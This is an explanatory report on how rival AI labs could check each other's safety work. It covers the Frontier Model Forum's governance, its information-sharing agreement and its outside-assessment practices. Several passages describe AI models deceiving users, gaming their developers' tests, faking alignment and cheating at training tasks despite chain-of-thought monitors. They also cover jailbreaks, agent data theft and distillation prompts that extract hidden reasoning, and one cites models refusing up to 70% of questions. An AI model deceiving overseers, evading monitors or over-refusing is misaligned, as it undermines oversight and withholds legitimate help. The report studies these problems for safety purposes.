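# The Frontier Model Forum and neutral brokers for cross-lab safety review

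## How rival AI labs can check each other's safety work

In a cross-lab safety review, one AI lab checks a rival's safety tests, safeguards or safety research, or the two labs check them together. Labs here are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Such reviews have been rare. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, which OpenAI (2025) described as the first exercise of its kind.

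The labs also have a standing channel for sharing safety information through the Frontier Model Forum ("the Forum"), an industry non-profit founded in 2023 and funded by its member firms' fees. The members share this information under a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025. Letting a competitor test a finding is different from sharing it, and the labs might need a broker for that. The broker would be a third party that receives material from more than one lab, sets the terms of review and settles disputes.

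### What there is to check

Capability tests measure how much harm a model could help someone do. They usually cover hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and a model's ability to operate without human help. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. Labs test safeguards by attacking them, and a prompting method that gets past them is called a jailbreak. When something goes wrong in use, or nearly does, the lab investigates, and its incident findings show where and how a safeguard failed. Alignment research is the study of whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended and how to train it to do so.

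In one simple OpenAI test, the testers put a password in a model's instructions, tell the model to keep it secret, and then try a series of tricks to get it out. The score is the share of attempts that the model resists. Anyone with the test prompts and access to the model can repeat the test.

Training results are harder to reproduce. On Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers report that a model trained on examples of cheating at test cases did not learn to cheat when the training prompts openly asked for the cheating. To confirm this, a rival lab would need the examples, the prompts and a model to train on them, so access to Anthropic's finished product would not be enough.

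Anthropic has also begun to gather its evidence into what it calls an affirmative case, a written argument about the risks from a misaligned model. The case combines evidence on capabilities and alignment, the safeguards in place, and the reasoning that connects them. When Anthropic released a pilot version, it knew of no such document from another lab. To review such a case properly, a reviewer would need some access to nearly everything described above.

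### Why a rival's check has value

Labs have a financial stake in the results of their own safety tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given that approach's record in other industries. They add that publishing more would not solve the problem, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

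That argument supports an outside check, but not specifically one by a rival lab. A rival adds familiarity, because its staff train the same sort of model, and it has built a different set of tests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists avoiding blind spots unique to one lab among the benefits of joint testing. The 2025 exercise offers modest support for this. OpenAI found that Anthropic's tests covered areas outside OpenAI's own priorities, including whistleblowing, but also reported that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched research OpenAI already had under way.

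A rival may also want to use the result. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points out that a developer may revise its own safety thresholds after hearing about a new capability or risk elsewhere. Doing so because of a wrong finding would be a mistake. The amount of research that needs checking will probably grow, too. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If an AI system produces safety research, somebody has to verify its claims.

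### Sharing, reporting and response

People who discuss what labs should tell each other often run together three activities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them by timing, direction and purpose, among other things:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
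| Timing | Ongoing, generally ahead of any incident | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

Suppose a lab finds a new jailbreak. Telling other labs about it so they can test it on their own models is information sharing. If someone has already used the jailbreak to cause legally reportable harm, the lab has to notify the responsible authority, which is incident reporting. Blocking the accounts involved and repairing the filter is incident response.

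The Forum keeps voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting because firms would share less if joining a sharing channel exposed them to reporting duties. Sharing would drop most for near-misses and early warning signs, which often fall below the threshold for a formal report and are better suited to a voluntary channel. The Forum handles only the voluntary side, and stated in slides for a workshop two days after the brief that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published the slides under the same title as the brief.

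Cross-lab safety review is closest to information sharing, since it is voluntary and can run in both directions, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the columns. A firm can share a finding, in the Forum's sense, without showing the evidence behind it, so the recipient may have no way to tell whether the finding is true.

### What makes labs hold back

Trade secrets are the obvious obstacle. To test a model well, a rival needs to learn what the model can do, how its safeguards work and where they break, which is also what the rival would most want to know for commercial reasons. Even ordinary access carries a risk, because a tester who can query a model at scale can train a competing model on its answers. This is called adversarial distillation when a company does it in violation of the owner's terms of service.

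Such suspicion already exists between labs. In August 2025, the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint tests, Anthropic barred OpenAI from using its tools. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Felstead argues that the possibility of a case may deter labs from cooperating even where the fear has little basis. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that regulators should issue guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google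 on AI Safety* (2026).

Testing by a rival may also increase a lab's legal liability. If a rival warns a lab in writing about a flaw and the lab releases the model anyway, anyone who later sues has a document showing that the lab knew. Elon Musk, who runs the competing lab SpaceXAI, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes the remark and concludes that the first lab to accept testing takes on a written record that its competitors avoid. Ehsan is an investment writer, not a lawyer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that outside verification, combined with industry-wide transparency standards, could instead reduce a company's liability by letting it show that it followed best practice. The net effect probably depends on whether the lab acts on the warning.

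Embarrassment is less well documented, but its likely source is easy to see. In its public report on the 2025 exercise, OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's models had refused up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests. OpenAI fairly presented this as caution that made the models less useful, but it was still publishing a competitor's weakness. Labs have been touchier with outsiders who have less standing. The California report cites earlier work that found companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws.

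Several of these worries stem from the fear that what a lab discloses will be used against it. The Frontier Model Forum says the value of information sharing in general "erodes quickly" if participants fear that it will expose them to a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Safety review requires more candour than information sharing, so the problem should be worse there.

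### Two labs, a club or a broker

The simplest arrangement is for two labs to deal directly. Felstead favours this route because it allows binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of technical expertise. It also leaves each lab to protect itself from the other, which the labs have done by keeping access narrow. The 2025 exercise covered only public models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the same two companies discussed a binding agreement in 2026 to continue testing each other. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, the draft again left out unreleased models, and each side promised to keep none of the other's data. The talks reached the contract stage and then ended, for reasons Ehsan describes as unknown.

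The number of direct agreements also grows quickly as more labs take part. Six labs that all wanted to review one another would need fifteen separate agreements, and lawyers would have to negotiate each one.

A club avoids that, because its members sign one set of rules and share with everyone inside. The Forum is the existing example, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Felstead classes it as a third-party intermediary, which is true in the sense that it built the legal and technical systems the firms use to exchange information. But the member firms pay for it and their representatives sit on its board. Its account of the channel also includes no procedure for deciding whether a member's finding is correct. A club like this is good at spreading a warning quickly, but less well placed to tell one of its own members that the warning was mistaken.

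A broker would act as an intermediary between the labs and answer to neither of them. The nearest existing practice is auditing. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely open sensitive material, under controlled terms, to financial auditors, potential buyers, hackers hired to test their security, and product-testing laboratories. An auditor usually examines one company and reports to outsiders, whereas a broker must satisfy at least two competing companies. Candidates include a safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), an independent evaluator and a standards body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US securities firms regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

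A neutral broker has three tasks. It takes custody of each lab's material and guards it from the other lab and from thieves until returning or destroying it. It sets the terms by deciding who may see what, which questions the review will cover, and how much of the result anyone may publish. It also settles disputes when the labs read the same result differently. A body can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. A firm that runs secure data rooms could manage custody without knowing anything about AI, while a respected group of researchers might judge a dispute well but have nowhere safe to keep a model.

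### An invented example: lab A and lab B

The labs and figures in this example are invented. Lab A announces a new training method that makes its model less deceptive. In lab A's own tests, the model misled its user in 12 of 100 trials before the new training and 3 of 100 after it. Lab B trains similar models and would like to adopt the method, but wants to check the claim first.

Lab A could be wrong in good faith in several ways. The model may have learned to recognise lab A's tests and behave well only on those. The graders may have missed subtler lies, or the improvement may have come from another change in the same training run. To tell these possibilities apart, lab B would want two versions of lab A's model that differ only in the new method, along with the training data and the records of the original tests.

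Lab A will not hand these over, because the data would show a competitor a lot about how lab A builds its models. Lab B also wants to protect its private set of deception tests. If lab A saw them, it could train its model to pass them, and a pass would then be little evidence that the model is not deceptive.

If the two labs deal directly, as labs did in 2025, lab B can run its tests on lab A's public model and count the lies. It cannot compare that count with a version trained without the method, so it learns how deceptive the model is but not why. It also exposes its test questions to lab A, whose servers process them. In a club, lab A could describe the method to every member, and lab B could try it on its own model. If that failed, lab B would not know whether the method was flawed or it had applied the method badly, and lab A would have told all its competitors about its research.

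A broker could run lab B's private tests on two versions of lab A's model, one with the safety method and one without, and give the labs only the counts. Suppose the tests count 12 lies per 100 answers without the method and 10 with it. Lab A objects that lab B's tests treat honest mistakes as lies. Lab B answers that lab A's own tests were too easy. Neither lab can inspect the other's tests to prove its point, and lab B still has to decide whether to use the method.

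## How the Frontier Model Forum is run and what its workstreams produce

The Forum is the only standing institution that the leading US labs already share, which makes it the first candidate for a broker. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, listed three tasks for its first year: identifying best practices, advancing safety research, and helping companies and governments share information. That October they hired Chris Meserole as executive director. He had run the AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining.

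### Legal form, money and board

The Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such a body serves its members' common interests, whereas a charity has to serve the public. US law allows trade associations to lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. Meserole (2026) cited the policy in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony to a congressional subcommittee, and promised not to advocate specific measures.

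In the same testimony, Meserole recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the Forum's own, which he argued would work better than setting up new institutions. He also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets companies share. These recommendations suggest that the Forum would be wary of a new body doing related work, though they are not lobbying for a particular bill.

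The Forum's budget is small. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced on the website Siviq, shows that members paid $2 million in dues and the Forum spent about half of it, including roughly $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. Those totals would fit a fee of $500,000 per firm, first from four founders and then from six members, though this is an inference. Three million dollars a year pays for working groups and papers, but secure testing of six companies' models would probably cost much more.

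According to the tax return, each voting member appoints one director. All six directors listed in the annual report work for member firms. Four of them hold policy or public-affairs posts, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

The founders planned for some outside influence. In their 2023 announcement, they promised to establish an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months, and they repeated the promise when they hired Meserole. In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum still said on its website that a global advisory board, with members from academia and civil society, would inform its work. By September 2026, it had removed that statement from the page. The Forum appears never to have named anyone to the board, and it has not publicly explained why it dropped the idea.

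### Who can join

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the conditions for entry. A firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a firm can qualify even if its best model is some months behind the leader's.

The safety conditions are more demanding. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research, including third-party evaluations, and must take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years.

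A firm can meet all of these conditions without ever having delayed a release, because the Forum asks for evidence of a process that could delay one. The published criteria include no procedure for rechecking members after they join.

Membership seems to have been stable since 2024. Meserole named the same six firms in June 2026, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was not among them. When the Forum released a rating system for jailbreaks in November, executives from five members supplied supporting quotes for *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, but nobody from Meta did. The missing quote is weak evidence of a change in membership, and there is no other public sign that Meta has left or that another firm has joined.

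### The five workstreams

The Frontier Model Forum mostly publishes short issue briefs and longer technical reports. In September 2026, its *Publications* page listed eighteen briefs, five technical reports and one research update. The work falls mainly under five workstreams: biology, cyber, nuclear, security and frontier frameworks.

The **biology** workstream has produced the most briefs. The Forum convenes a working group of biosafety experts from inside and outside its member firms, and these meetings have informed papers on how to classify biological safety tests, where to set danger thresholds and how to prevent misuse. The brief most relevant to cross-lab review, from March 2025, proposes three tiers for reporting test results. Labs would publish the first, share the second only within trusted expert networks and keep the third private. The aim is to gain the benefits of openness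 without giving attackers useful details or drawing attention to dangerous ideas. A broker would face much the same sorting problem, made harder because some details are commercially sensitive as well as dangerous.

**Cyber** covers the hacking abilities of models and their use in defence. A November 2024 brief introduces security professionals to the defensive uses, and a February 2026 technical report covers managing advanced cyber risks. Meserole's testimony gives a fuller idea of the Forum's thinking. He argued that the newest models' hacking skills fit a long trend and should not have surprised anyone. He cited, among other evidence, an early 2025 forecast that leading models would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, about a year later. Most of the leading models scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for its Mythos model.

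**Security** is about protecting AI systems themselves. The Forum published a baseline of security practices in July 2024 and, in June 2026, a brief on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The brief separates four layers: the model, the software "harness" around it, the environment it runs in and the external tools it can use. According to Meserole's summary, the model and harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, so developers should put firm limits on the environment and the tools. He gave the example of an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker could exploit that combination to steal the data, so for riskier uses no single agent should have all three abilities.

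**Nuclear** is the newest workstream. It was not in the December 2025 annual report but was on the Frontier Model Forum's website by June 2026. The workstream's only listed publication is a January 2026 research update, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*.

**Frontier frameworks** are the policies in which labs set out how they will handle the most severe risks. The Forum's technical reports describe a two-stage process. A lab first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the lab adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

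The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes several ways to carry out the first stage, including relative assessment, which compares a new model with models the lab has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an earlier one, the lab can draw conclusions about its relative risk without starting again. However, any mistake in the earlier evaluation carries over to the new assessment.

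### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also supports outside research through the AI Safety Fund. The founders and several philanthropic donors, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and investor Jaan Tallinn, launched it with more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The later annual report gives the total as $12 million.

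The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second gave more than $5.2 million to 11, chosen from over 100 proposals. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, somewhat less than the "more than $10m" the Forum reports having allocated. Direct grants or running costs may account for the difference. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research.

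One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, build the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, many with original laboratory photographs, measure how well a model can troubleshoot practical work with viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. A shared test makes cross-lab review easier because two labs can compare results without revealing their private tests to each other. It is less useful for detecting a model that its developer has trained to do well on known questions.

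The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the AI Safety Fund at first, with plans for an advisory committee that included independent experts. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a rigorous selection process for the second round, but the handover removed a layer of separation between the labs and the people who study their models.

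### What the Forum wants from outside reviewers

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a technical report on third-party assessments as part of its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* series. The report is the closest the Forum has come to describing how an outsider should check a lab's safety work. It covers practices that members use or have considered, but doesn't require members to adopt them.

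The Forum gives outside assessors three functions. They can confirm a lab's own work, test its claims by different methods (which the Forum calls "robustness"), or supplement its staff with extra expertise. Within these functions it describes several kinds of assessment, each with its own weakness:

| Function | Assessment | What the outsider does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Replication | Runs the lab's tests again | Needs a near-identical model and full records, which are often hard to provide |
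| Confirmation | Methodology review | Checks whether the tests measure the right thing | Cannot catch mistakes in how the lab ran them |
| Confirmation | Holistic review | Follows the reasoning from test results to safety conclusion | Relies on documents, which may not match the working system |
| Robustness | Open-ended assessment | Applies tests of its own choosing | Quality varies and qualified experts are scarce |
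| Robustness | Adversarial testing | Tries to get past the safeguards | Depends on the testers' skill and may miss new attacks |
| Supplementation | Specialist help | Designs tests for the lab's internal use | Does little to check the lab's claims |

Assessors usually replicate only some results. They might choose those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, such as a finding that a model falls just short of being able to do AI research by itself. The Forum reports that replication often reveals subtle problems, including scores that change with small differences in wording. A methodology review looks for a different sort of error, such as relying on hacking puzzles that may measure a model's skill at puzzles better than its ability to attack a real system.

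In the invented example of lab A and lab B, a full review would need both approaches. Repeating lab A's tests would show whether the drop from 12 deceptive answers to 3 was real, at least on those tests. Lab B's private tests, an open-ended assessment, could show whether the improvement extended to questions lab A had never seen.

The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also says assessors should prove they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. The Forum accepts that some tests may benefit from a version of the model with limited safety training, which lets an assessor see what the model can do without its usual restraints. But the developer chooses when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment should go.

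Brundage and colleagues want much more. They define auditing as rigorous verification based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and they propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. Both sides accept that reviewers need some confidential material and must protect it. Who decides how much is enough is a harder question. If the lab under review decides, it can withhold the evidence that would settle the matter, such as a version of lab A's model without the new training for comparison.

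The Forum names METR and Apollo Research, two independent evaluators, as examples of organisations that bring their own methods. It does not discuss rival labs as assessors. It recommends feedback between assessors and developers during a holistic review, but offers no other procedure for handling disagreements between them. Its list of unfinished work, much of which a broker would have to do, includes accreditation for assessors, common methods, secure places to test dangerous capabilities, stable funding, and rules for sharing findings without exposing proprietary information.

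### What the workstreams leave out

None of the five workstreams is devoted to alignment research, although the founders promised in their 2023 announcement to coordinate research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check). No brief or technical report on the Forum's list has either subject in its title. In its report on capability assessments, the Forum noted that some developers test whether models can deceive people or undermine human control, but it excluded methods for determining a model's alignment from the report's scope.

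The main exception is the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026). A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour, and the Forum notes that they have already caught models cheating at their training tasks and pretending to be aligned. The Forum considers monitoring a useful layer of defence but "not a silver bullet", because it works best against harms that require complex reasoning. A model may be able to cause simpler harms without writing out any revealing steps.

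The AI Safety Fund also pays for some alignment work. Its first round supported work on identifying deceptive behaviour, and its second included a grant to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. However, these grants fund new methods, while lab B needs to find out whether an existing method works as lab A claims.

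The Forum does not appear to have publicly judged any named member's safety work. Its technical reports describe practices across the member firms without attributing a method to any one of them. Meserole came closest in his testimony, where he discussed Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by name. He relied on Anthropic's own figures and on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and described what the models could do without grading either company's safeguards. The board's structure makes this reticence easy to understand, because any verdict against a member would come from an organisation that the member helps fund and oversee alongside its competitors.

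## What the Forum's agreement lets members share, and where it stops

The Forum passes information between its members under the sharing agreement of March 2025, but it does not grade their safety work. It spent the preceding year working with the firms' lawyers and technical experts to determine what the firms could exchange and what legal protection they would need. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gave the first public outline of the agreement.

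The Forum appears not to have published the agreement, but its announcements, a progress update, a policy brief and testimony to Congress show what kinds of information the agreement covers, which firms may receive it and what they may do with it. Outsiders cannot learn from these sources whether a sender may restrict an item to some members, how long recipients may keep it, whether their contractors may see it, or what happens to a firm that misuses it.

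### What a member may send

Suppose an engineer at a member firm finds a prompt that gets the firm's model to help plan a cyberattack, and suspects it would work on rival models too. Her firm can send the prompt through the Forum if it falls under vulnerabilities, threats or capabilities of concern, the three categories listed on the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page.

A vulnerability is a flaw that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A firm might share who the attackers are, how they got in, or what technical traces they left. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as hacking, operating without human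 control, or helping someone build a biological weapon.

The engineer's prompt is a jailbreak, so it counts as a vulnerability. Her firm can send the prompt itself, not just a description, because the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 includes "artifacts" among the things members may share. The other firms can then test the prompt on their own models.

The Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve somebody attacking a model. A model that misleads its users when nobody is attacking it is less clearly covered, though the definition is broad enough that this behaviour could count as a weakness that compromises safety. The Forum also describes the agreement as a way to manage key risks to national security and public safety, so a jailbreak that only makes a model swear would probably fall outside its purpose.

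### Who may receive it and how they may use it

Only member firms may currently receive information under the agreement, although the founders also wanted the Forum to help governments share information. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that all six members are parties to the agreement. He called it a "side agreement", which suggests it is separate from the membership terms. The public summaries include no requirement that a firm share information in order to receive it.

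A firm that receives an item may apply it only to a covered use. The Frontier Model Forum listed nine of these in its May 2026 brief on information sharing:

| Covered use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection | Improve systems that detect threats, and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development | Change how it trains models for safety, for example by generating training data that closes a known gap |
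| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures before an incident |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including automated ones and simulated attacks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and independent evaluation |
| Safety guidance | Inform its internal policies and compliance procedures |
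| Monitoring | Improve systems that spot unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in its own systems |

The Forum repeats in nearly every entry that the purpose must be safety or security. This rules out the most obvious abuse, which is using shared information to compete. For example, if lab B learns through the Forum that lab A's new model has become much better at finding software flaws, lab B's security staff may prepare for attacks that use this ability, but its product managers may not use the news to plan a competing feature.

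The Forum has not published any method for checking whether firms respect the limit. A firm can restrict access to a file, but it cannot make its staff forget what was in it, and some of them may work on both safety and products. The rule probably works best for material with little commercial value, such as a list of hackers' accounts.

It is unclear whether the covered uses allow cross-lab safety review. A recipient may use shared material for vulnerability assessments only of its own systems. The published wording for model evaluations and safety research has no such limit, and the entry on research mentions enabling "independent capability and safety evaluations". A firm could reasonably conclude that it may use shared material to test a rival's public model. But as far as the public summaries show, the agreement would not give the firm further access to that model or require the rival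 to respond to the results.

### Five items, sorted

The table below sorts five items that labs might want to exchange. It is an interpretation of the public summaries, and the agreement's unpublished text may define the categories more broadly or narrowly.

| Item | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Yes | The Forum names jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability |
| An attacker's profile | Yes, if the attacker targets a model | The Forum names "potential threat actors" as an example of a threat |
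| A test showing dangerous biology skill | Yes, at least the result | Help with biological weapons is a capability of concern |
| A full safety case | Not as a whole | Some of the evidence fits, but the argument that connects it does not |
| Lab A's training method | Unclear | It is a remedy for a flaw, and the categories describe flaws and dangers |

The term "attacker's profile" clearly covers a person who has tried to break into a lab's systems or manipulate its model. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for help with ordinary business emails and uses them in a scam has arguably done neither. The Forum may still treat this as a threat. Before the agreement, the Forum briefed members on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which describe how people misuse OpenAI's models.

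A firm could tell the others that its model had reached a dangerous level of skill on the biology test. The test questions and the model's answers are more sensitive because they may contain details that an attacker needs. Under the Forum's three-tier scheme for biology results, some information should stay private even from trusted experts. A recipient might therefore learn the conclusion without seeing the questions and answers that support it.

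A full safety case, like Anthropic's affirmative case, would include some items that the agreement lets members share, such as known jailbreaks and capability test results. Lab A could send those parts, but a reviewer at lab B would not see the reasoning, which is the part that most needs a second opinion.

Lab A's method for making a model less deceptive is the hardest to classify, because it is not a vulnerability, a threat or a dangerous capability. However, the Forum reported in its February update that members had shared "enhanced safety protocols", without explaining the phrase. If those protocols include remedies, lab A could probably send its method, and lab B could use it under the heading of safe development.

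The agreement seems best suited to information that the recipient can check alone. If lab A reports a jailbreak or an attacker, lab B can run the jailbreak on its own model or search its own records for the attacker's traces. But lab B cannot confirm what lab A's unreleased model can do, or why lab A's training succeeded, without access that the agreement does not appear to provide.

### What members have shared so far

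The Forum tried out the channel before the firms signed anything. It arranged briefings for researchers at other member firms on several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and on OpenAI's threat reports. Because this work was public, the briefings tested whether the right people could reach each other more than whether firms would share secrets.

By February 2026, according to the Forum, members had exchanged the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities and whole collections of jailbreaks. It said this had supported the firms' efforts to make their models safer. In May it went slightly further, saying that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

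The Forum has also used the agreement to produce shared resources on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate user or an attacker. One example is a detailed question about how a virus spreads. The resources include documents on emerging practice for how models should answer such prompts and data for testing the models. In February the Forum said it aimed to reveal more about this work later in the year. Its September 2026 publications list had no further update on information sharing after the May brief.

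The Forum has not disclosed how many items members exchanged, how many firms contributed, or which safeguards changed as a result. These accounts are therefore consistent with one firm sending two hundred jailbreaks while the other five sent almost nothing, or with all six contributing equally. The improvements could be anything from a blocked phrase to a redesigned filter.

An outside test gives a rough idea of how much the members' defences still differ. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, attacked four leading models under identical conditions to measure the cost of making each one help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but FAR.AI broke the defences of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company, for less than $300 each.

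Google had been party to the agreement for sixteen months by then. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, since Gemini 3.1 was already among the leading models at the start of the year and the OpenAI model was newer. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting entirely of defences that other developers already used. Google may not have learned of those defences through the Forum, or it may have known about them but not yet applied them to that model. Either way, the members still did not have the same level of safeguards after three years of common membership and more than a year of formal sharing.

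### Sharing information about distillation

The best-documented use of the channel concerns a shared commercial problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) relayed the report a day later.

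The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 brief *Adversarial Distillation* explains how such copying works. A copier might ask a model to solve hard science problems and show its reasoning, then save each question, answer and chain of reasoning as training data. Labs usually hide the full reasoning from users, so copiers look for prompts that make the model reveal it. They may also submit a draft chain of reasoning and ask the model to improve it, or ask the model to grade another system's answers and explain the grades.

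Ordinary customers do all of these things too. A student may want to see every step of a solution, and a software company may use one model to grade another. This makes copying hard to detect from a single conversation. Sharing could help because a copier who spreads requests across several labs may look harmless to each, and because an account blocked by one lab may reappear at another.

The Forum treats distillation as a safety risk because the copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole also told Congress that if the copier releases the new model openly, anyone can use it for attacks without getting past the original lab's defences. Labs have an obvious business motive to prevent distillation as well, since a company that copies a model avoids much of the cost of developing one. The safety and business motives are difficult to separate, but the agreement's covered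 uses include only safety.

It is also unclear whether the agreement covers distillation. Distillation might count as a threat, since someone who breaks a lab's terms of service arguably has unauthorised access. But the Forum's public summaries of the three categories do not mention it or establish whether the reported exchanges took place under the agreement or alongside it. Two months after Bloomberg's report, Meserole was still asking for clearer legal guidance on what firms may share, which he said would be especially valuable for distillation.

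Rivals can cooperate against distillation fairly easily. All three companies lose when an outsider copies their models, and a list of suspicious accounts gives Google little it could use against Anthropic. If Google wanted to review Anthropic's training methods, there would be no common opponent, and learning those methods would help Google compete.

### Why a firm might take without giving

Voluntary sharing has a free-rider problem, because a firm can benefit from others' disclosures without making any of its own. Suppose labs A and B have each found a different jailbreak that works on both models. Telling the other lab costs 2 points, for staff time, legal checks and the risk of revealing something useful. Hearing about the other lab's jailbreak is worth 5. The figures are invented, and each cell gives the payoff to lab A and then to lab B:

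| | Lab B shares | Lab B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A shares** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **Lab A keeps quiet** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If lab B shares, lab A gets 3 points by sharing and 5 by keeping quiet. If lab B keeps quiet, lab A gets −2 by sharing and 0 by keeping quiet. Lab A is 2 points better off keeping quiet whatever lab B does, and lab B faces the same choice. Both therefore keep quiet and get 0, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had shared.

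The waste grows with the number of firms. With six members, one disclosure could be worth 5 points to each of five recipients, or 25 in total. The disclosing firm still bears the whole loss of 2 points and receives none of that benefit.

Economists studied this problem in computer security before AI labs faced it. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled firms that share what they know about protecting their systems. Each firm spends less on its own security once it can use the others' knowledge. Sharing can still leave the firms better protected, and it lets each reach a given level of security at lower cost. But unless firms have some incentive to contribute, each tries to rely on the others' spending, and together they invest too little.

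Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result. In their model, sharing and security spending reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable when customers can easily switch between competing products. AI labs sell fairly similar products, so by this reasoning they should gain a lot from sharing. It is unclear how far the result applies to them, though. A bank can usually describe an attack on its computers without revealing much about its loans, whereas a lab that reports a dangerous new capability also tells its rivals how good its model is.

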